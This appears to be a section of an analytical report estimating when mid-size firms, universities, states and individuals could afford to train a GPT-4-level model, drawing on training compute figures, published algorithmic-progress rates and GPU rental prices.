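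Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, using about 3 billion parameters for each token. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs roughly $1 million. The model scored 90.0% on MMLU-Redux and 96.3% on HumanEval in tests by Ciarfaglia and colleagues. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly on answers from its larger ones.

A small model can still be expensive to train. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3 8B, which would cost about $2.8 million. Qwen3 8B has fewer parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it needs more compute per token because it uses all of them for every token.

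OpenAI and Alibaba are giants that built large models before their small ones, so they already had the data, engineers and teacher models. Ciarfaglia and colleagues work for a more ordinary company, the Italian IT services provider Engineering Group. It is larger than a mid-size firm, with more than 10,000 employees, but it spent an amount that a mid-size firm could afford.

The company trained EngGPT2 from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens and released it in March 2026. The work took about 250,000 A100-hours, which the team prices at €2 each, or €500,000 in total. EngGPT2 came within four points of GPT-4 on programming (64% on HumanEval) and school mathematics (88% on GSM8K), but fell well short on general knowledge (75.5% on MMLU-Redux). The gap would probably be wider on MMLU itself, because gpt-oss-20b scored about four points lower on MMLU than on MMLU-Redux.

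More computation would probably have helped EngGPT2, whose training took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of our estimate for gpt-oss-20b. Utilisation averaged 21% in pretraining and only 8% in a later stage focused on reasoning. Matching gpt-oss-20b's computation on the same chips at 21% utilisation would take 1.1 million A100-hours and cost €2.2 million. That is several times what OpenAI's run would cost at rental prices, but within the $3 million we assume for a mid-size firm.

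A mid-size firm could therefore probably have paid for a GPT-4-level run by 2026, although none is documented as having done so for $3 million or less. The main obstacle now is probably a lack of motive, since anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, use it commercially and run it on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Engineering Group built its own model because it wanted control over every stage of development and a model that was strong in Italian and complied with European AI law.

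Training from scratch can give a worse result than adapting a free model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil model that Murai Labs trained from scratch on rented chips. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance on tests of knowledge. Murai Labs also adapted Google's open-weight Gemma to Tamil, and that version answered more everyday questions well. The two models differ in many ways, but Murai Labs lists the small amount of text used to train the from-scratch model as one possible cause of its weaker results.

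### Universities and non-profits

The best-documented GPT-4-level model is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in December 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It scores 86.4% on MMLU, the same as GPT-4, and 57.5% on GPQA. Ai2 also published the training data and code, so other groups can check and repeat the work.

According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days to train the first version of the model, at a cost of $2.75 million. It then continued the last stage of training for 21 days on 224 chips to produce version 3.1. Those additional 113,000 chip-hours bring the total to just under $3 million, which is the whole budget this report assumes for a mid-size firm.

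This sum includes the cost of crashes, evaluation and several attempts at each post-training stage. It leaves out method development, which Ai2 did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the speed Ai2 reports, training the 7-billion-parameter version once would take about 210,000 H100-hours, or another $430,000.

Ai2's own results show how much the match with GPT-4 depends on reasoning. Before post-training, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged about 77% across the four subject groups of MMLU. Post-training raised the score by about nine points and took only nine of the 56 days spent training the first version. The post-training data included long worked solutions written by other models, so Ai2 also relied on teacher models.

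Few university groups could do the same. Buying 1,024 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $31 million. *Olmo 3* lists 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. If each core contributor cost $150,000 a year, a year of their work would cost $4.5 million, more than the computing.

The $100,000 assumed for a university group would buy 50,000 H100-hours, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Engineering Group used roughly that much compute, so a university group that spent the money well in 2026 could expect a model somewhat below GPT-4. Under the baseline, university groups can first afford to train a GPT-4-level model in September 2026. If the cost of gpt-oss-20b's training run has fallen at the baseline rate since August 2025, it reached $100,000 in September 2026, but no published run confirms this.

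Even a group with the money would need a bigger cluster than most academics have. A typical academic project uses four chips, which would take 17 months to complete 50,000 chip-hours of computation.

Academics also have little reason to spend a year matching an old model. They can study many research questions with small models, which a group can train repeatedly under different conditions. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers who study how language models learn "on modest compute".

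### States

Switzerland had the money and the chips, but its model still fell short of GPT-4. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released the 70-billion-parameter model in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and twice what DeepSeek used for V3.

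The main run took around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime, worth $12 million at $2 an hour. The team estimates that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $18 million. CSCS granted the time on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, so no research group paid for it from its own budget.

In Ai2's tests, Apertus scored 70.2% on MMLU and 27.9% on GPQA, barely above guessing. Its scores were low partly because its developers had other goals. They removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including from older collections. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. They also excluded post-training examples with overly restrictive licences.

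Apertus also lacked the reasoning training that raised Olmo 3's scores. It averaged about 70% on MMLU's subject groups before post-training and about the same afterwards. But Olmo 3 was already seven points ahead before post-training, with less than half the parameters and about a sixth of the computation. Reasoning training therefore explains only some of the gap, and the published scores aren't enough to determine how much of the rest came from the data rules, the languages or less efficient methods.

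Staff were also a constraint, because a state can buy thousands of chips more quickly than it can assemble a team that keeps them all working on one model. The report on Apertus credits about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. Engineers at CSCS had to work around a fault in the chips' driver software, a Linux bug that crashed machines, and storage that was too slow. They expected a failure every few hours, so the system saved its progress every 250 steps.

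The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, has since released Apertus 1.5, with reasoning and multimodal input. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

LLM360, an open-model project led from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, released a stronger model, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, at the end of 2025. Ai2 measured it at 88.4% on MMLU and 64.0% on GPQA, above GPT-4 on both. At the speed of the Apertus run, training a model of this size costs about $800,000 per trillion tokens of text. Even ten trillion tokens would cost $8 million, far below the assumed state budget of $50 million.

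Poorer states could pay too. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would spend if it bought chips to train a national model:

| Chips | Length of run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150 days | $8.4 million |
| H100 | 90 days | $13.9 million |
| A100 | 90 days | $32.5 million (Mexico) |

Nearly all of this cost is hardware, with electricity and other running costs making up less than 5%. The study says Brazil's 16% import duty adds several million dollars, but its H100 totals for the two countries differ by only about $20,000, so either that claim or the table is wrong.

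The cheapest plan's $8.3 million would buy about 210 H100s, if each costs $30,000 plus the study's 30% for installation and integration. Over 150 days, those chips would supply about 765,000 chip-hours. At the speed Ai2 reports, the main pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 780,000 chip-hours. If the team were as efficient as Ai2's, the plan would therefore just about cover that stage, but not post-training or experiments. Renting the same hours at $2 each would cost about $1.5 million, though the state would not own the chips afterwards.

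A state that mainly wants a model in its own languages can spend less by continuing to train an existing model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 GPU-hours on H200s, a later version of the H100, for the stages that led to a released model for Indian languages. At $3 an hour, that is about $160,000, excluding tests and discarded runs. A government that can afford to train from scratch may still choose this route because it costs less, though it gives less control over what the model learned first.

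### Individuals

Puro-2B is probably the strongest model trained from scratch for roughly what an individual could spend, although a university laboratory made it. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Puro-2B*) trained the two-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s, Nvidia graphics cards for home computers. The run took 22,514 card-hours, which they value at $6,900, or about 31 cents an hour. That is within the $10,000 budget assumed for an individual.

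In tests by its developers, Puro-2B came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Alibaba reported that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 61% on MMLU, 25 points below GPT-4. A model from a shorter training run costing $4,400 surpassed the older Qwen2-1.5B. Vergnes's $998 model, described earlier, is a better example of what one person has done alone, but it is hard to compare with Puro-2B because their developers used different tests.

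The team cut training costs by using 8-bit arithmetic and a variant of the Muon optimizer. They also ordered the data so that the best examples came late in training, then averaged six saved versions of the model. They estimate that the ordering and averaging together made the run 2.4 times as cost-effective as training on shuffled data.

By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, Puro-2B took 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, one-fifteenth of our estimate for gpt-oss-20b. At Puro-2B's price per operation, gpt-oss-20b's computation would cost about $107,000. That is close to a university group's budget, but it would have to fall tenfold before an individual could afford it. However, training a model with ten times as many parameters on home graphics cards would probably be much less efficient, because the cards have little memory and exchange data slowly.

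Someone working alone would face other difficulties. An investment firm donated computing to the Tsinghua team, which used up to 96 cards at once. The run would take 117 days on one machine with eight cards. The $6,900 covers only active training, not the work of the paper's 11 authors. A newcomer can avoid some of that work because the team released its data and code.

### The projection of $250,000 by 2026

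We can compare each model with the price projected for its release date. As before, the low end of each range counts from January 2022 and the high end from August 2022.

| Model | Released | Cost of run | Projected price | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40–80 million | | 86.4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | About $1.0 million | $0.7–1.5 million | 90.0% (Redux) | |
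| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About $0.42 million | $0.44–0.95 million | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | $12 million | $0.40–0.85 million | 70.2% | 27.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | $3.0 million | $0.28–0.61 million | 86.4% | 57.5% |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | €0.5 million | $0.20–0.44 million | 75.5% (Redux) | |

The projection was about right for the final training run. OpenAI and Alibaba trained models that roughly match GPT-4 on its own tests, at close to the projected cost. No published run from 2026 both matched GPT-4 and cost $250,000. But if the cost of a run like gpt-oss-20b's has halved each year since August 2025, which is much slower than the baseline, it fell to $250,000 by May 2026.

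This conclusion holds only if gpt-oss-20b matches GPT-4 and its reported hours are complete. Olmo 3.1, whose costs are much better documented, cost five to eleven times the projected price. Some of that excess went to repeated runs and evaluation, which a count of the final run alone would exclude.

The projected price also applies only to developers as skilled as OpenAI or Alibaba. Engineering Group spent more than the projected price and still fell short of GPT-4, and Switzerland spent at least 14 times as much.

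The evidence suggests that the total project costs much more than projected. Tripling $250,000, as before, gives $750,000 for a project in 2026, but Olmo 3's final runs and one run of its smaller version alone come to $3.4 million. A year's pay for the core contributors would bring that to about $8 million, about ten times the projection. A developer who reused Ai2's published data and methods could avoid much of this cost, but nobody has shown that the whole project can be done for $750,000.

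The factor of three looks reasonable for small projects. *It's All Training* (2026) counts every job a team ran on its cluster while generating a training text with language models. The whole project took 16,044 H100-hours, 2.6 times the 6,145 spent producing the final text, not counting salaries.

That count leaves out the help of a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied about 81,000 examples totalling 133 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, these would cost about $1,300, compared with $32,000 for the team's own computing, so buying a stronger model's answers adds little to a later developer's costs.

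Such help can greatly improve a model. Ciarfaglia and colleagues had a strong and a weak Qwen3 model answer the same questions, then trained EngGPT2 to prefer the better style of answer. This stage raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.7% to 57.3%. All of the post-training took 4,000 of the project's 250,000 GPU-hours. Alibaba and Ai2 also used other models' outputs, and OpenAI may have done so. The projection's algorithmic rate left out this kind of help, so the price of matching GPT-4 may have fallen at the projected rate partly because developers could train on stronger models' outputs.

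## How fast followers cut the computation needed: estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about one-eightieth of the computation that outsiders estimate it used for GPT-4. If the two models are equally capable, the computation needed fell about sixfold a year between their releases, or 4.3-fold a year counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. The baseline assumes only 2.7-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites researchers' estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

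### A rate fitted to the models of 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the baseline's halving time of 8.4 months. They started with DeepMind's formula, in which a model's loss falls as its parameters *N* and training tokens *D* increase. To allow for better methods, they replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

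N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here *Y* is the date a model came out, *Y₀* is a fixed reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. If a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2018 model that had twice as many parameters and the same amount of training text, effective parameters have doubled in two years. The researchers chose the rates that best fit all their models at once.

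Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text, so savings in parameters and in text multiply. If effective parameters double every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, the compute needed halves every 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D) months. The affordability formula uses the same rule to combine algorithmic and hardware progress.

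The models came out between 2012 and 2023. The researchers looked only at pre-training and compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that explained about 91% of the variation in held-back data. Its 95% interval for the time it takes the compute needed to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold reduction a year. The central estimate is 2.7-fold, which most writers round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study.

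This method has trouble separating the effects of better algorithms and bigger budgets, because both came over the same years. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, returned to these problems in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. He called a critique by Parker Whitfill potentially "devastating", because it implies that the growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Using updated data, his review gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

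### Catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the best models, beyond the gains from larger training runs. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the least training compute any developer has needed to match an ability that earlier models had already reached. The date when someone can afford to train a past frontier model depends on catch-up progress.

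Frontier progress is hard to measure because measuring it would require experiments nobody has run, such as training a huge model with 2012 methods. A researcher can measure catch-up progress with only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Catch-up progress may also be faster, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published it. Scher took ability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For every fifth point on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached that score with less compute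 than any model before them. A line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in compute.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
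| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, which gave more weight to the scores with better data and excluded the top three. The result was 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in the title.

The higher figure depends heavily on a single row, the one for a score of 45. Its line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this row, the weighted mean falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold.

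GPT-4 scores 21.5, so the row for a score of 20 is the most relevant to the affordability dates. Its ninefold fall is based on eight models released between March 2023 and July 2025. When Scher left out one model at a time, the result ranged from 8-fold to 33-fold. Keeping only the models with the most reliable compute estimates excluded GPT-4, moved the start of the line to July 2024, and raised the fall to 40-fold. Ninefold is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain estimate for the period since GPT-4.

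Scher's own expectation for the following year, after considering other studies, was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### The dispute over Scher's result

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the fast rate was mostly due to two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median was still 16-fold, and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong but noted that dropping two models had still changed the mean considerably.

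Undisclosed training compute is a related problem. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of how much it used. Including o1 would have made that line less steep.

Shah also argued that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index is also biased toward newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. A new model can therefore beat GPT-4 on the index without matching it on the tests used to judge GPT-4 at its release.

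Reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model scored higher and took an eleventh of the compute to train. But it wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions, and answering them cost about $38, roughly eleven times the older model's $3.40.

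Scher considers this a minor issue because running a model on a single task is usually cheap. That is fair for someone who uses the model occasionally, but less so for a firm with millions of customers. Reasoning also doesn't explain the whole saving, since Scher found the two models very close in ability before any reasoning training.

Another reader raised distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one. The small model may take little compute to train, but that does not show that anyone could have built it without the stronger model. In his review, Ho gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Scher saw no reason to exclude such models, since followers will have stronger models to learn from. But a developer gets the large compute saving from adopting distillation only once. Further savings have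 to come from better teachers or better ways of learning from them.

By the end of the exchange, the two held fairly similar views. Shah thought Scher's method overstated catch-up progress but agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate.

### Shah's forecast for September 2026

Scher and Shah both based their forecasts on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Each predicted the least compute any developer would have needed to reach a score of 65 one year later. The costs below again use a price of $160,000 per 10²³ FLOP.

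| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | $300,000 ($30,000 to $3 million) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | $480,000 ($96,000 to $1.6 million) |

Shah's central forecast implies that the computation needed falls 13-fold in a year. If the forecast was right, a mid-size firm could by now pay to train a model far better than GPT-4. Shah expected this kind of test to exaggerate catch-up progress, for the reasons given above.

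The deadline has passed, but no published result settles either forecast, partly because Artificial Analysis has changed the index. According to Globaia, a website that charted AI progress with the index until November 2026, version 5 re-scored only the newest models, so the index can no longer show progress since 2023. A score of 65 on the new version is not the same as the 65 that Scher and Shah meant. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now includes a separate Progress Index, which combines results from several evaluations but uses yet another scale. To check the forecasts properly, someone would have to run the original ten benchmarks on cheaply trained models from 2026.

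### Typical models and record-setting ones

Estimates also differ because some researchers measure typical models and others measure only the most efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides both measures for the same 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU.

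Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Among ten major developers, the least compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in roughly two years, or about 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. These three rates cover almost the whole range of published estimates, although they all come from one set of models and one test.

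The record falls faster partly because models vary widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. When developers release more models, some will beat the record by luck or by specialising in the test, even if methods have not improved. An estimate that understates a model's compute can also set a false record.

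A record therefore shows when somebody could first train such a model cheaply. A university group that trains one model once should expect a more typical result unless it can copy the record-setter's methods and data. Those methods are not always public. The same study found that some companies trained small models up to 61 times as efficiently as the typical small developer.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points to slower progress. It analysed about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. It fitted an upper limit to the scores that earlier models had reached with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models exceeded it. The old limit still held closely on four of six benchmarks, and it kept rising only in mathematics. If the best score for a given amount of compute hardly changed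 on most tests, followers can't have been cutting the compute needed for those scores 16-fold a year.

### Other ways to estimate the rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining 38 benchmarks. Shah was one of the co-authors. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

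C = k × log(F) + b

The constant *k* is the ability gained from more compute alone. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, across three generations of its Llama family, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate *k*. The first two generations give fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The result is a frontier rate, and the researchers left out models they believed were distilled, so it should be lower than the catch-up rate. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold. In an appendix, they tried a method much like Scher's. Its median was about tenfold, with individual results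 from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered it unreliable. Scher replied that their preferred method was no more reliable, because it estimated *k* from only 12 models.

In his 2026 review, Ho's best guess was that the computation needed falls tenfold a year, counting all kinds of training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He also gave a reason to doubt such a high rate. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

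Ho attributes much of the difference to better data. Beren Millidge argues this most fully in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Developers now filter web text carefully and add material written by experts or by other models.

Research on the price of using models also finds a figure of about threefold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. When they kept only open-weight models, whose sellers face more competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was threefold a year, which they credit to better algorithms. The decline was 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

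*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as consistent with the threefold rate for training. The agreement may be a coincidence, because developers can lower the price of using a model by spending more on training it. The paper cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

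Some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with small LSTMs, an earlier design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

They then projected these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012:

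| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| DeepMind's better balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The total is 2.1-fold a year. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, progress over a decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they assume for hardware. The projection extrapolates a long way, because their largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. They also ran no experiments on better data.

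The two large savings offer little help to someone trying to match GPT-4 today. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so switching to one can't reduce the computation. OpenAI finished training it five months after DeepMind published its formula for balancing model size and training data, so GPT-4 may already have had that saving too. A follower has to rely on newer inventions, better data and distillation.

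Scale also complicates the estimate for 2012 to 2023. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes supposes that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers changed only the size of their models after 2018, a study of progress over time could still count an extra tenfold gain, which would not help a follower trying to match a 2018 model. One reader replied that the Epoch AI data include models of many sizes from the same period, which should help separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms, but agreed that the result is very noisy.

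Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and DeepMind's correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the computation needed less than tenfold since 2018. He considers Amodei's fourfold yearly rate implausible if it refers to algorithms alone. He roughly divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of training GPT-2 into sixfold from hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the chips more efficiently and eightfold from data. Algorithms and data together would therefore have cut the number of operations 40-fold, which is within the 19- to 77-fold range calculated earlier from the chips OpenAI used.

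The most direct test at small scale, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, September 2026), combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 to train models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest data and methods cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The number of operations for GPT-2 fell at a similar rate, 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold a year.

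Patel and Han did not study later training, distillation or text written by other models, which are probably the main reasons small models have improved so quickly since 2023. Their tests were also fairly easy. The 1.57-fold rate is best treated as the gain a small developer could get from public web data and published designs alone.

An individual's run would also be much larger than these experiments. At the assumed rental price, $10,000 buys about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 600 times Patel and Han's largest run and about half the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues projected their results. The very slow progress they expect at 10¹⁶ FLOP is therefore weak evidence about progress at the scale $10,000 buys. An individual still couldn't benefit from inventions that only help at the scale of today's largest models.

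*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this limit, in which ability stops improving if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But it also suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might get steadily better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The bias towards large scale may partly reflect where the biggest developers have put their effort.

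### An individual's date at each rate

The dates below combine each rate with the baseline's 1.4-fold yearly fall in hardware cost. One column starts from GPT-4's training cost of $50 million in January 2022, like the baseline. The other starts from gpt-oss-20b's training cost of $420,000 in August 2025, which must fall 42-fold to reach an individual's budget of $10,000.

| Yearly fall in compute | Starting from GPT-4 | Starting from gpt-oss-20b |
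|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (public data and designs, small runs) | November 2032 | May 2030 |
| 3-fold (pre-training, 2012–2023) | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 9-fold (Scher, scores near GPT-4's) | May 2025 | January 2027 |
| 16-fold (Scher's median) | September 2024 | October 2026 |

At the two faster rates, it should already be possible to match GPT-4 for $10,000. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, as in Scher's data, moves the predicted dates 14 months later, to July 2026 and November 2025, but those have passed too. No documented model has matched GPT-4 for that amount. The closest, Puro-2B, was probably far behind on MMLU. Rates of 9-fold or more a year may describe how quickly small models catch up on the index, but they do not describe how quickly the cost of matching GPT-4 on the tests of its day has fallen.

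Starting from gpt-oss-20b avoids that problem but assumes that the model matches GPT-4 in every respect, when it knows less general information. It also assumes that an individual can get the data and methods that OpenAI kept private. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the two starting points give dates only three months apart. If it falls sixfold a year, as it did between the releases of GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b, an individual could afford the run in about May 2027, a year earlier than in the baseline.

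## The price of computing hardware for small buyers

The baseline includes a 1.4-fold yearly fall in cost from better chips, based on Scharre's assumption that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years. Price-performance has improved slightly faster than that since 2023, measured by what buyers pay for chips. But individuals and university groups usually rent chips by the hour, and rental prices rose in 2026.

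### What a dollar of chips buys

Price-performance, a chip's peak operations per second per dollar of purchase price, depends on which operations and which chips an analyst counts. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations, although developers usually train AI models with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. In an older study, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, but every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs on the market.

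For its latest estimate, Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by the money spent on them. It multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Scharre's figure of 2.1 years falls within that interval.

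If the doubling time is 1.7 years, an individual could afford a GPT-4-level run in February 2028 instead of June 2028, and a university group could afford one in June 2026 instead of September 2026. Across the whole interval of doubling times, the individual's date varies only from September 2027 to August 2028.

Epoch AI's data includes chips designed by Google and Amazon, priced at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but a customer who rents one also pays Google's margin. Leaving these chips out changes the trend very little. The best Nvidia chip on sale at the end of 2025, the GB300, offered 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 had in early 2023, a rise of 47% a year.

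### What an H100 costs to rent

Rental prices have followed a much less regular path. The figures up to April 2026 come from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys chip rental companies and their customers. Its ranges cover the middle half of prices. The August figure is a median from Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing, and the October figure is the median of 36 advertised prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

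| Period | One-year contract, per chip-hour | On demand, per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out |
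| August 2026 | | $3.38 |
| October 2026 | | $3.53 |

The middle of the price range for a one-year contract fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% over the next five months. Buyers often pay less than the advertised price. In October 2026, the median advertised price was $3.53, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74.

MosaicML's offer of September 2022, $450,000 for 40 days on 256 A100s, works out at $1.83 per chip-hour. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 and cost 1.5 times as much to rent at the October 2026 transaction price. The price per operation therefore fell only 2.1-fold in four years, halving about every 45 months rather than every 25 months as in the baseline. A year earlier, when an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, the price per operation had fallen 3.4-fold in three years, halving every 21 months.

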